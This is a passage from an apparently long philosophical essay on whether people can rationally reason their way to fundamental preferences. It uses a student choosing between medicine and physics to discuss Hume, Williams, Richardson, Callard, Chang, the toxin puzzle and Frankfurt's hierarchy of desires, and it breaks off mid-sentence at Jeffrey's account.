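# Whether agents can rationally build their own preferences from reasons, and how such preferences change

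## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its standard form starts from the agent's preferences and works out which choices fit them. It does not explain where those preferences came from or whether the agent could have reasoned its way to different ones. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, contrast this with a more common view of agency, which they illustrate from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people also form and revise their idea of what is worth pursuing. Decision theorists have mostly left it to others to ask whether an agent can do that rationally, by thinking about reasons.

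A student holds two university offers, one for medicine and one for physics. In March she prefers medicine. She spends some weeks thinking about what the working days would be like, why she wanted to be a doctor, and what she would be sorry to give up. By May she prefers physics, and she would say she has reasons. It is hard to say what happened. She may have learned something about the two careers, or noticed what she had wanted all along. Or her thinking may have created a new preference.

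### Preference orders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning someone's own ranking of one thing against another. The student strictly prefers medicine to physics (medicine ≻ physics) if she ranks medicine higher. She is indifferent between them (medicine ∼ physics) if she ranks them equal. She weakly prefers medicine (medicine ≽ physics) if she ranks it at least as high, so weak preference covers both strict preference and indifference.

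Decision theorists usually add two requirements. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C; the same then holds for strict preference. Suppose the student has a third offer, for law, and in March ranks medicine above law and law above physics. In May she moves physics above medicine. If she changes nothing else, she now ranks physics above medicine, medicine above law, and law above physics, which violates transitivity. To restore it, she has to rank either physics above law or law above medicine. So a person who wants to keep her preferences transitive often cannot change just one of them.

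Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt, because most people have never compared most things. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes three ways a comparison can be missing. There may be one ranking that the person would reach by reflecting or learning more. There may be several rankings she could settle on, with nothing yet to determine which. Or she may be unable to settle it at all, as when someone has to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If the student had no view in March, it matters which case she was in, because her thinking would uncover an answer that was already determined in the first case and help to create one in the second.

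The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each better title costs only $500 in salary, but prefers assistant to full, because it pays $1,000 more. The academic starts with the full professorship and pays a corrupt dean a $20 bribe to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to move to the associate post, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

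Someone who sees the whole series coming can avoid this by stopping partway. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people with foresight. Put in terms of the contracts, the dean announces three steps in advance:

1. The academic can pay a small sum to keep the full professorship, and the matter ends there.
2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post for nothing, and accepting it ends the matter.
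3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers a free swap of the full professorship for the assistant post.

At step 3 the academic would take the assistant post. Foreseeing this, the academic would accept the associate post at step 2. At step 1 the academic is therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus a small sum, and pays the sum, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

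The argument assumes that for each swap the agent prefers, there is some sum of money small enough to be worth paying for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls far from uncontroversial. Some philosophers also think circular preferences can be reasonable. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one step, for a negligible increase in pain and $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, but in the end he would gladly give back the fortune to return to zero. More important for the student, Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant from the first offer to the last. The money pump is therefore an argument against having circular preferences at one time, and it does not settle whether she did anything wrong by ranking medicine first in March and physics first in May.

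### Utility, and two ways to change one's mind

If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and also meet two technical requirements about gambles, a theorist can represent them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Utility in this modern sense represents preferences the agent already has, whereas nineteenth-century economists used it as a measure of pleasure.

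Here are some invented numbers for the student. "Success" means ending up as a doctor or as a research physicist.

| Option | Chance of success | Utility of success | Utility of failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Physics, in March | 0.5 | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| Physics, after good news about research jobs | 0.8 | 55 | 35 | 51 |
| Physics, after she comes to care more about research | 0.5 | 75 | 35 | 55 |

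In March, medicine leads physics by 50 to 45. Either of the changes in the last two rows would put physics ahead. An observer would see her turn down the medical school in both cases, but the two changes are of different kinds.

A lottery is a simpler example of the difference. Someone offers you one of two tickets, and you are indifferent between them. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket has the winning number, and you strongly prefer it. Your preference for winning over losing is the same as before, but a derived preference has changed. A derived preference is one you hold because of another preference together with a belief, while a fundamental preference rests on no other preference you have. The good news about research jobs also changes a derived preference. The student still ranks being a doctor above being a physicist (60 to 55), and only her estimate of the chances has changed.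 In the last row, she has learned nothing about her chances, but her ranking of the two lives has reversed.

One rough way to find a person's fundamental preferences is to keep asking why she prefers one thing to another. The student prefers medicine because it is secure, and she prefers security because she does not want to worry about money. Eventually she can only answer that she just does prefer one thing to the other. People reach this point at different preferences. One student wants to help the sick because she wants to be admired and thinks that helping them will bring admiration, while another wants to help them for its own sake.

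Not every preference change that follows new information is a derived one. Suppose the student lost interest in medicine after hearing that her brother had died, though she learned nothing from the news about medicine or physics. The news caused the change but did not combine with a deeper preference to justify it. Standard theory handles derived changes easily but treats fundamental preferences as fixed, and some economists go further and hold that tastes never really change. A person can uncontroversially reason from wanting to win to wanting the left-hand ticket, so the hard version of the question is about fundamental preferences.

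### Preferences as states of mind

All of this assumes that a preference is something in the agent's mind, which economists have not always accepted. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that redescribe what people do, and mentalism as the view that they are real, as electrons are, even though nobody observes them directly. Both sides can explain why a man leaves his office for a café by saying that he prefers to have coffee and believes there is coffee at the café and none in the office. The mentalist takes this explanation to refer to two mental states that caused the walk, while the behaviourist takes it as a convenient summary of the walk and others like it.

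According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, most economists never went as far as Samuelson, but Dietrich and List find behaviourism still influential in economics and dominant in some subfields. They mainly criticise a 2008 defence of "mindless economics" by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory and that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim would not follow even if the first were true. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and ruins as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also reject the first claim, because sciences keep finding new kinds of evidence, and what people report about themselves may be one of them.

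The student may have reasoned her way to physics, or her tastes may have drifted while she happened to be thinking. If both theories predict the same choices, then on Gul and Pesendorfer's view there is no difference between them, and so no question of whether she reasoned well. A behaviourist can record that she would have chosen medicine in March and physics in May, but has no mental state to identify as the conclusion of her reasoning.

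On the mentalist view, a person can form a preference by reasoning. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) describes reasoning as a conscious act in which a person brings some attitudes to mind and forms a new one from them. A person who would rather bike than walk, and rather walk than drive, may conclude that she would rather bike than drive, and so form a preference she did not have before. Dietrich and Staras distinguish this from reasoning about attitudes, in which a person finds out what her attitudes already are. If a student notices that she reads physics books every evening and infers that she must prefer physics, she has acquired a belief about a preference she already had. The cycling example shows that people can reason to new preferences, but it starts from two existing preferences, so it leaves open whether people can reason to fundamental ones.

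### Reasons, and two senses of "rational"

The student thinks she had reasons, but the word "reason" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude, while a motivating reason is one that actually moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be what moves the minister. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The benefit to the company is then a motivating reason but not a normative one. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. In an example from Dietrich and List, a man prefers to drive recklessly and is unmoved by the danger,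 which is still a normative reason against his preference.

When deliberation goes well, a person attends to the reasons that really count and is moved by them. Someone who says she came to prefer physics for good reasons is claiming roughly this. Her claim may be true if she dwelt on how much she likes long problems and that is a good reason to prefer physics, but it is probably false if she was moved by a wish to annoy her father, however carefully she thought.

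"Rational" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2013) distinguishes a thin, formal sense, common in economics, from a thicker, substantive one, common in philosophy and ordinary speech. In the thin sense, a person is rational if her attitudes are coherent, for example if her preferences are transitive and she revises her beliefs properly when she gets new information. This places no limit on what she may want. The view is usually associated with David Hume, who held that reason cannot condemn a preference as such. In the thick sense, the content of her preferences matters too, so a self-destructive preference can count as irrational even if it coheres with all her others.

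A thick standard can fault the student's ranking in two ways. She may attend to the wrong features of her options, or she may attend to the right ones and weigh them badly, for instance by letting a slightly shorter walk to lectures outweigh forty years of work that bores her. Her ranking could be transitive in either case. Dietrich and List add that many economists go beyond their official definition by assuming that people pursue their own interest, which is a claim about the content of preferences.

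### Three questions and the evidence for them

The first question is whether reasoning can produce a fundamental preference or can only work out the consequences of preferences a person already has. If it can produce one, the second question is whether that preference is rational, in both the thick and thin senses, and whether it is the agent's own or only a product of her upbringing and circumstances. The third is whether she must stick to the preference, whether she may revise it, and whether it in fact lasts. A person could answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Someone might think, for example, that the student did reason her way to physics, but that she reasoned badly and will return to medicine by the autumn.

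There are several kinds of evidence, and none bears equally on all three questions. Philosophical argument can show whether the idea of reasoning to a fundamental preference makes sense, and what follows from denying that it does, but not how often anyone reasons this way. Formal models and theorems establish exactly what follows from stated assumptions, but their bearing on real agents depends on whether those assumptions are true of them. Laboratory experimenters can vary the reasons people consider while holding other things fixed, though usually over a short time and with little at stake. Field studies and surveys can follow people through decisions that matter to them, sometimes for years, but so much else happens in the meantime that it is hard to tell whether the reasons caused the result. Researchers can give a language model the same case many times and change one reason at a time.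 But they observe only its output, so the dispute between mentalists and behaviourists arises again over whether a stable and well-argued ranking of options is a preference in the sense that the student has one.

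## Philosophical arguments over whether reasons can settle what to want for its own sake

Suppose the student's preference for physics rests on a fundamental preference for finding things out over looking after people. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have reasoned her way to that fundamental preference or whether her reasoning had to start from it.

### Hume's argument

The classic argument that reasons cannot settle what to want for its own sake comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume opens by attacking the common idea that reason and passion conflict over what a person does, and that a good person follows reason. By "passion" he means any desire or emotion.

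Hume first argues that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects, and that neither kind moves anyone to act without a desire for it to serve. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes. Hume then argues that desires, like other passions, cannot be contrary to reason, because they do not represent the world and so cannot be false, as beliefs can. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. He allows that a passion can be called unreasonable, but only when it rests on a false belief, and even then the belief is what is unreasonable. He therefore accepts that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

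Hume can easily explain how good news about research jobs would move the student towards physics. But if her ranking of the two lives reversed, he would have to say that something other than reason caused the change.

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is the easier part of his argument to resist. It may be true of thirst, but someone who prefers research to medicine usually has a view about what is good in research, and she could be wrong about it. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Joseph Raz takes almost the opposite position to Hume's. He assumes that people's reasons come from facts about the value of what they might do, and argues that merely having an end gives nobody a reason to pursue it or to take the means to it. If the student aims to become more famous than her cousin, and that aim is worthless, having it gives her no reason to do what would achieve it. Raz sees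 no special puzzle about reasoning to new ends, because people can have good or bad reasons for their ends, as for anything else. But he needs facts about value to be reasons even for people who do not care about them, and Bernard Williams doubted that anything could be a reason in that way.

### Williams on what counts as a reason

Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if she has some motive that the action would serve, while on the external reading it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams argues that such claims are true only on the internal reading.

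Williams begins with a simple model, on which every desire gives a person a reason to do whatever would satisfy it, and rejects it with an example. A man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though he thinks he does and his desire for gin would explain his drinking it. A motive gives someone a reason only if neither the motive nor the belief connecting it to the action rests on a mistake. People can also have reasons they do not know about. If the student would gladly take a scholarship she has not heard of, she may already have a reason to apply.

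Williams then lists what a person can do when she deliberates from her existing motives, and he includes far more than people usually associate with Hume. The table applies the list to the student.

| What the agent does | How the student might do it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the easiest, cheapest or most pleasant way to get something | She picks the physics course with the shorter journey | A derived preference |
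| Fits several wants together, for instance by spacing them in time | She studies physics now and leaves medicine for a second degree | Usually a derived preference |
| Decides which of two conflicting wants matters more to her | She sets curiosity against security and gives curiosity more weight | Possibly a fundamental preference |
| Works out what would count as getting something she wants only in outline | She decides what "a useful life" would be for her | Philosophers dispute this |
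| Drops a want that rests on a false belief | She finds out that most doctors do none of the research she had pictured | A derived preference |
| Imagines an outcome in detail | She pictures a night shift and stops wanting it, or pictures an unsolved problem and starts to | Possibly a fundamental preference |

Williams also takes a broad view of where deliberation starts. A person's motives include her loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and emotional reactions, as well as her desires in the ordinary sense, and they need not be selfish. He thinks deliberation can remove motives and add new ones, but that it can add them only if the person's existing motives give her something to reason from.

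His example of such a person is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to it. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to join. Williams argues against them like this:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
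2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does on purpose. An external reason holds whether or not he is motivated, so it cannot explain anything unless he comes to believe in it and acquires a new motive.
3. The family's stirring speeches might give him the motive, but that is not enough. For the reason to be a real one, he must acquire the motive by thinking about the matter correctly.
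4. Correct deliberation has to start from something that already moves him, and nothing that moves Owen leads to the army. If something did, his reason would have been internal all along.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. John McDowell replied that Owen might come to see the matter correctly through something like a conversion, and that the reason could have existed before he saw it. That is a fair point about reasons, but it does not help the student much. She says she reasoned her way to physics, but if McDowell is right, someone can have a reason to want something without being able to reason his way to wanting it. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, John Brunero examines newer arguments for Williams's view, based on an analogy with reasons for belief, on how people reason with one another, or on a link between reasons and good deliberation. He concludes that none gives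 enough reason to accept the view, so it remains a serious position but lacks a decisive argument.

Williams accepts that critics can call someone with bad motives cruel, selfish or imprudent, and that they may be right. He objects when they add that the person is irrational, which he calls "bluff" if nothing in the person's own motives supports it. He rejects charges of irrationality in the thick sense, but keeps a thin sense of "rational" that demands much more than coherence.

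If vivid imagination counts as deliberation, as Williams's generous list allows, it is hard to say what a person could not reach by deliberating. Williams accepts this, and sees no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He thinks the vagueness is harmless, because whether someone has a reason may itself be vague. Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar worry about idealised values, where the vagueness is less obviously harmless. Williams's theory therefore does not settle whether the student reasoned her way to physics. She imagined the two lives and came to want one of them more, which lies somewhere between working something out and being converted. A more detailed account of reasoning about ends might place it more exactly.

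### Richardson: making a vague end precise

Henry Richardson focuses on cases where someone wants something only in outline. The student wants to be useful. She cannot deduce from this what to do, and she is not looking for a means either. Treating patients is one form that being useful might take, whereas a bus ride is only a means of getting to the hospital. Richardson uses the term "specification" for the move from a vague end to a more definite one. Whatever satisfies the definite end must also satisfy the vague one, and the definite end must add a substantive detail, such as how, when or for whom.

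The student might first think of two ways to be useful, healing patients one at a time and building instruments that thousands of doctors will use. She compares each with the other things she wants, such as working on long problems, living near her sister and not lying awake over mistakes. Building instruments suits most of them but not her wish for people to thank her, and she decides she can do without the thanks. She now wants to build medical instruments as part of what she lives for.

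The obvious objection is that she could have specified the end in any way she liked. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to answer that a person should specify an end so that it yields the best fit among all her ends. Trained perception helps her notice which of her ends a situation involves. He extends the method to ultimate ends, including her idea of a good life as a whole, but offers no formula for the best fit. Eugene Garver, reviewing Richardson's later book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), quotes his remark that nobody can usefully formalise practical reasoning as having a logic of its own.

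A follower of Hume can reply with a dilemma. If building instruments is what the student meant by being useful all along, or if her other ends already favour it, then she has worked out a consequence of what she wanted, and her new preference is derived. If her ends left the matter open, then several specifications fit equally well, and she did not choose among them by reasoning. Fit also depends on the ends a person starts with. Someone who grew up caring mostly about status will find that the most prestigious way of being useful fits best.

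Richardson's best answer is to reject the idea that preferences come in layers, with fundamental ones supporting the rest. If a person's ends support one another, as her beliefs may, then she can want something for its own sake and also have reasons for wanting it that come from her other ends. She can revise any end in light of the others, including those she could not defend when someone kept asking her why. This seems to describe what people do when they think hard about their lives, and it lets reasoning help shape what they want for its own sake. But it describes an agent adjusting ends she already has, and some people seem to acquire ends that nothing in their old lives gave them reason to adopt.

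### Callard: acting on a value one does not yet grasp

Agnes Callard thinks people do change what they value, and that they can do so rationally. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) contrasts two ways of changing oneself. One is self-cultivation, which she illustrates with a visit to relatives in Hungary, where most dishes contain meat. She decided that her vegetarianism was making her a bad guest, so she started eating meat and tried to learn to enjoy it, because she thought a good guest takes pleasure in the food. She already valued hospitality and could see in advance what the change was for.

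Bill's case is different. He has never liked classical music, but he takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a symphony subscription. He suspects that music has a value he cannot yet describe. He is not trying to relax or impress anyone, and the concerts take time and money from the things he does care about. Callard calls this aspiration. An aspirant starts with a vague sense of a value and acts on it to understand the value better, relying on teachers to tell him when he is getting it right, until the value is his own. By then Bill will believe that music is good, respond to it with feeling, find that it gives him reasons to act, and regard all of this as justified.

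It is hard to say what reason Bill has for going to his first concerts. If he goes for the value of music, he is claiming an appreciation he does not yet have, but if he goes for something he already wants, he is not after music at all. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, proposes that he acts on a new kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, meaning roughly anticipatory. One side of this reason, such as a good grade or chocolate at the interval, appeals to him as he is, and the other reflects the person he is trying to become. She argues that such reasons are not internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

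Paul Katsafanas (2019), in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees that people do what Bill does but sees no need for a new kind of reason. He once hated running and wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, and these were reason enough to run. As running got easier, he had less reason not to do it, and he noticed pleasures he had missed before, such as holding to his course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run throughout, though they changed as he did.

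He also denies that a reason with two sides is unusual. An athlete who looks for a strong opponent wants to win and wants the win to be in doubt, and nobody needs a special theory to explain him. He likewise sees nothing unusual in pursuing something without being able to say quite what is good about it. A person arguing with a friend may know that they are arguing about who is at fault but not what resentments are driving the argument. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024), another review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no actual desire to engage in them.

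Katsafanas seems to be right that Bill has an internal reason to take the class, because Williams's idea of motivation is broad enough to include Bill's suspicion that he is missing something. But this does not show that Bill or Katsafanas reasoned his way to a fundamental preference. Katsafanas had good reasons for each run, and his love of running grew out of the runs, but he never concluded from those reasons that running was worth loving. The same may be true of Bill. If so, a person can rationally choose activities that lead to a new preference, while the preference itself may come from practice and habit. Callard would answer that this separates two parts of a single activity, since Bill listens in order to hear what is good in the music, and hearing it changes him. If he is learning what is good about music, his new preference is more like a conclusion than a habit.

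That answer works only if there is something good for Bill to learn. Callard says she simply assumes the changes she discusses are for the better. A recruit to a cult may also begin with a dim sense of something valuable, lean on mentors and finish with a new set of values, so the steps alone don't distinguish him from Bill.

### Chang: creating a reason

Ruth Chang thinks that people sometimes still have a decision to make when they have nothing left to learn about their options. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she imagines someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist. He has looked into both, pictured himself in each, taken advice, and become practically certain that his reasons, which in Chang's phrase have run out, do not favour either. He would just pick one of two cans of soup, but choosing a career that way seems wrong, and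 a sensible person goes on deliberating. Yet if he is sure that his reasons do not settle the matter, it is hard to see what he could be deliberating about.

Chang's solution is that he is deciding what to make a reason. She divides deliberation into two stages.

1. He weighs his given reasons, meaning those he has without willing anything. If they favour one career, he should choose it.
2. If they have run out, he can take some consideration, such as the thrill of performing, to be a reason for him. This is an act of will, and it creates what Chang calls a voluntarist reason. Together with his given reasons, it may now give him most reason to join the circus.

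The agent wills a reason, not an option. Suppose you cannot decide between a banana, which has potassium, and a pear, which has vitamin C. If willing the banana were enough to make it the better choice, the potassium would count twice, and you could just as well have counted the vitamin C twice. Willing an option can also make it worse. Someone who must choose between betraying a friend and letting a stranger suffer may have less reason to let the stranger suffer once he wills the suffering.

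Chang thinks that people become who they are partly in this way. Two women might start with the same given reasons, but one might take the sight of a rare steam train as a reason and the other the sight of a rare stamp. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) extends the account to love. If you have been seeing Harry casually and he needs a kidney, your given reasons may not settle whether to offer him one of yours. By committing to him, you make his need a reason for you to offer it.

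### The bootstrapping objection

Many philosophers think that nobody can create a reason just by deciding or willing something. Michael Bratman raised the problem about intentions, and John Broome later named it the bootstrapping objection. Suppose the reasons for and against doing something do not settle whether you should do it, and you decide to do it. If your intention were itself a reason, it would settle the matter, and you would be obliged to do the thing merely because you had decided to. Samuel Clarke brought a similar charge against Thomas Hobbes. More recently, G. A. Cohen objected to Christine Korsgaard's view that all reasons come from the will, arguing that it would let a Mafioso give himself a reason to shoot the kneecaps off his rival.

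Chang replies that the objection works only against people who think that all reasons come from the will. On her view, voluntarist reasons can never override given reasons, and the Mafioso has decisive given reasons not to injure his rival's knees. She also asks us to imagine a world where reasons bear only on whether to tie one's shoelaces with a single or a double loop. If someone there makes the efficiency of the single loop her reason, the choice is arbitrary, but nobody would object to it. So Chang thinks the real complaint is about the terrible acts that voluntarist reasons might justify, and that her limits on those reasons answer the complaint.

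In 2009 Chang held that the Mafioso cannot create any reason to harm his rival. In 2013 she allowed that he may end up with more reason to shoot than he had before, though never enough. One awkward result, which Chang herself states, is that a woman who has committed to a husband who beats her has less reason to leave him than she would have had without the commitment, though she still has most reason to leave. Some readers will take this as a fact about how commitment works, and others will take it as a sign that commitment does not create reasons.

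Chang's reply deals with the Mafioso, but less clearly with Broome's objection. That objection applies even when the choice is not wicked, as long as the reasons are in balance and a decision is supposed to create an obligation. Chang's theory is about exactly this situation. She can say that her agent wills a reason and not an act. But someone who finds it incredible that deciding on the circus makes it the right choice will find it almost as incredible that deciding to count the sequins as a reason does. Christian Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, examines several versions of Broome's argument against treating mental attitudes as reasons and argues that all of them fail.

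Chang does not claim that the trapeze artist has a reason to create one reason rather than another. She compares willing a reason to stipulating what a made-up word means. One can have good reasons for stipulating something, for example that it is better to take charge of one's life than to toss a coin, but it makes no sense to ask for a reason for choosing one meaning over another. If Chang is right, a person's reasons limit what she may want for its own sake, and she settles it herself within those limits. The student might accept that as a description of May, but she could not then tell her parents that the reasons had favored physics before she made them do so.

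### The toxin puzzle and the wrong kind of reason

All these accounts are about people who look for something good in the thing they might come to want, but the wanting itself can also be good in some way. In 1983 Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who shows you a toxin that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable machine will read your intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, because he pays hours before you would drink it. You may not hypnotise yourself or arrange a penalty for backing out.

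The prize is hard to win, even though most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. You win it by intending to drink, but you know now that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and it is very hard to intend to do something that you expect to have no reason to do. The prize gives you an excellent reason to have the intention, but intentions seem to respond only to reasons for doing the thing intended. A few philosophers disagree. David Gauthier argued that if adopting a plan makes your life go better, it can be rational to carry the plan out.

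Philosophers call the prize a reason of the wrong kind. Chang uses Derek Parfit's terms for the distinction. An object-given reason comes from the thing an attitude is about, and a state-given reason comes from the benefits of having the attitude.

Preferences raise the same problem. Suppose an uncle offers the student $10,000 if she prefers medicine to physics at midnight, whatever she goes on to study. If a pill could produce that preference, she would have a good reason to take it, by Raz's principle that someone with an undefeated reason to bring something about has reason to take any one of the steps that would do it. But she apparently cannot think about the $10,000 and conclude that medicine is the better life. The offer has no bearing on medicine, and if reasoning moves between the contents of attitudes, as it does on Broome's account, she cannot reason from the offer to that conclusion.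 Unlike the person in Kavka's case, she does not have to foresee a change of mind, because the uncle does not care what she does afterwards. So the problem cannot come only from having to carry out an intention once the reward has been paid or withheld.

Real people can be in the same position. Callard's reason for learning to enjoy meat was that a good guest enjoys her food. That is a fact about enjoying the food rather than about its taste. Katsafanas wanted to like running before he liked it. Both had what Harry Frankfurt calls a higher-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. Neither could argue themselves into the new taste, so both had to work on it over time.

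In a 2006 paper on reasons for preferences, Piller distinguishes content-related from attitude-related reasons, which is roughly Parfit's distinction, and argues that preferences can have reasons of both sorts even if beliefs cannot. On his view, the uncle's money is a reason for the student's preference itself, not just a reason to acquire it. The contrast with belief is somewhat plausible. A belief is correct only if it fits the facts, and a payment for believing that the Earth is flat does not make it flat. It is much less clear that a preference has to fit anything. If we ask for reasons to prefer medicine, we are asking what would be good about preferring it, and one good thing is the $10,000.

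Piller also tries to explain why this sounds wrong. One explanation open to his side is that we confuse having a reason with being able to respond to it by thinking. A man waiting to take an exam has good reason to be calm, but going over his reasons will not calm him. Likewise, the student may have a reason to prefer medicine even though that reason is of no use to her when she deliberates. Williams could not accept this as it stands, because he starts from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on. The disagreement is partly about what to call a reason. Both sides can agree that the money would justify taking the pill and that she cannot acquire the preference just by reflecting on the money.

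That shared point is a problem for Hume. If preferences were like thirst, with nothing to get right or wrong, it would be odd for the uncle's reward to seem irrelevant. It seems irrelevant because, when the student considers which life to prefer, she thinks about the two lives. A follower of Hume can answer that this is only a fact about human psychology, and that creatures who could want something because they would be rewarded for wanting it would be no less rational than we are.

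### What arguments from cases can settle

Nearly all these arguments rest on imagined people, and this method works best when everyone agrees about the case. Hardly anyone thinks the man with the petrol has a reason to drink it, so his case is enough to refute the view that every desire gives a reason. One clear case of a person reasoning her way to a new fundamental preference, without starting from anything she already cared about, would refute Hume in the same way.

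Such cases are rarely clear, because each side can redescribe them. Callard admits that examples "collapse under theoretical pressure". If she says that Bill came to value music without deriving this value from his old ones, a stubborn opponent will reply that he must already have had some appreciation of music, or that the change merely happened to him. Williams makes a similar move with a man who needs medicine but says he does not care about his health. Williams suggests that we say the man has reason to take the medicine because we suspect that, at some level, he wants to be well. If a Humean can always add a hidden desire, such cases cannot count as evidence for or against the Humean view.

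Philosophers sometimes disagree even about the verdict on a particular example. Raz discusses one of Broome's, in which you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent the hunger, but so would killing yourself. Broome thinks it obvious that you have no reason to kill yourself. Raz thinks you may have a very weak one, and that mentioning it sounds absurd because people who mention a reason usually mean a weighty one. He then changes the case so that your only reason for staying alive is to water a flower that will die within days anyway, and asks whether the answer is still so obvious. Each philosopher judges the example in light of the principle it was meant to test.

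Cases also contain assumptions that we cannot check by thinking about the case. Chang acknowledges assuming that reasons run out. Other philosophers believe that they never do, and would say that her trapeze artist has not yet seen which career his reasons favour. A real tie and a difficult question may feel the same to the person choosing. Similarly, a philosopher can stipulate that one student was moved by her reasons and another by a mood, and ask what follows for each. To find out which of them a real student resembles, someone would have to vary the reasons she considers and see whether her preference changes with them.

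## Philosophical arguments over whether a self-made preference is the agent's own

Suppose the student reasons well and settles on physics. Her mother still objects that the preference belongs to a physics teacher her daughter admires, and that in a year her daughter will wonder why she had it. The mother accepts that her daughter has the preference and will choose where to enrol because of it, but she doesn't think it is her daughter's own. This is different from objecting that the preference is bad, since people can have foolish preferences that are entirely their own.

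### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Most later writers start from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and thinks people share these with many animals. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain first-order desires.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats drug addicts may want to feel their craving because he thinks that would help him treat them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and may even make sure he can't. Another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this second kind of want a second-order volition. The man must already have some desire to work, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug at all.

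Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". Animals and small children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever and can deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt reserves the word "person" for those who do care. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since most of us would still call an adult human a person even if he had no second-order volitions.

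Three drug addicts show how the theory deals with ownership. All of them have the same irresistible craving.

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second of these desires to win. By taking sides he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own. He can therefore say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his, although in a literal sense the craving is in him.
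- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he takes no side between them.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it. But he wants it to win, so he has made it his own, and he takes the drug of his own free will.

On this account, the student's preference for physics is her own if she wants it to determine where she goes. If she notices that she is drawn to physics mainly by the teacher, and wishes this did not move her, she is more like the unwilling addict.

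Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, on any basis or none. So the student's preference for physics could be her own even if she endorsed it on a whim. She could also reach it by impeccable reasoning and then wish that it did not move her, in which case it would not be her own. If Frankfurt is right, good reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a preference one's own.

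### Preferences among preferences

Frankfurt wrote about desires, but decision theorists compare options. In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to express the same idea in their terms. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people rank propositions, which are ways things might be. That a man prefers smoking to abstaining is itself a way things might be, so he can rank that too. A reluctant smoker has two preferences:

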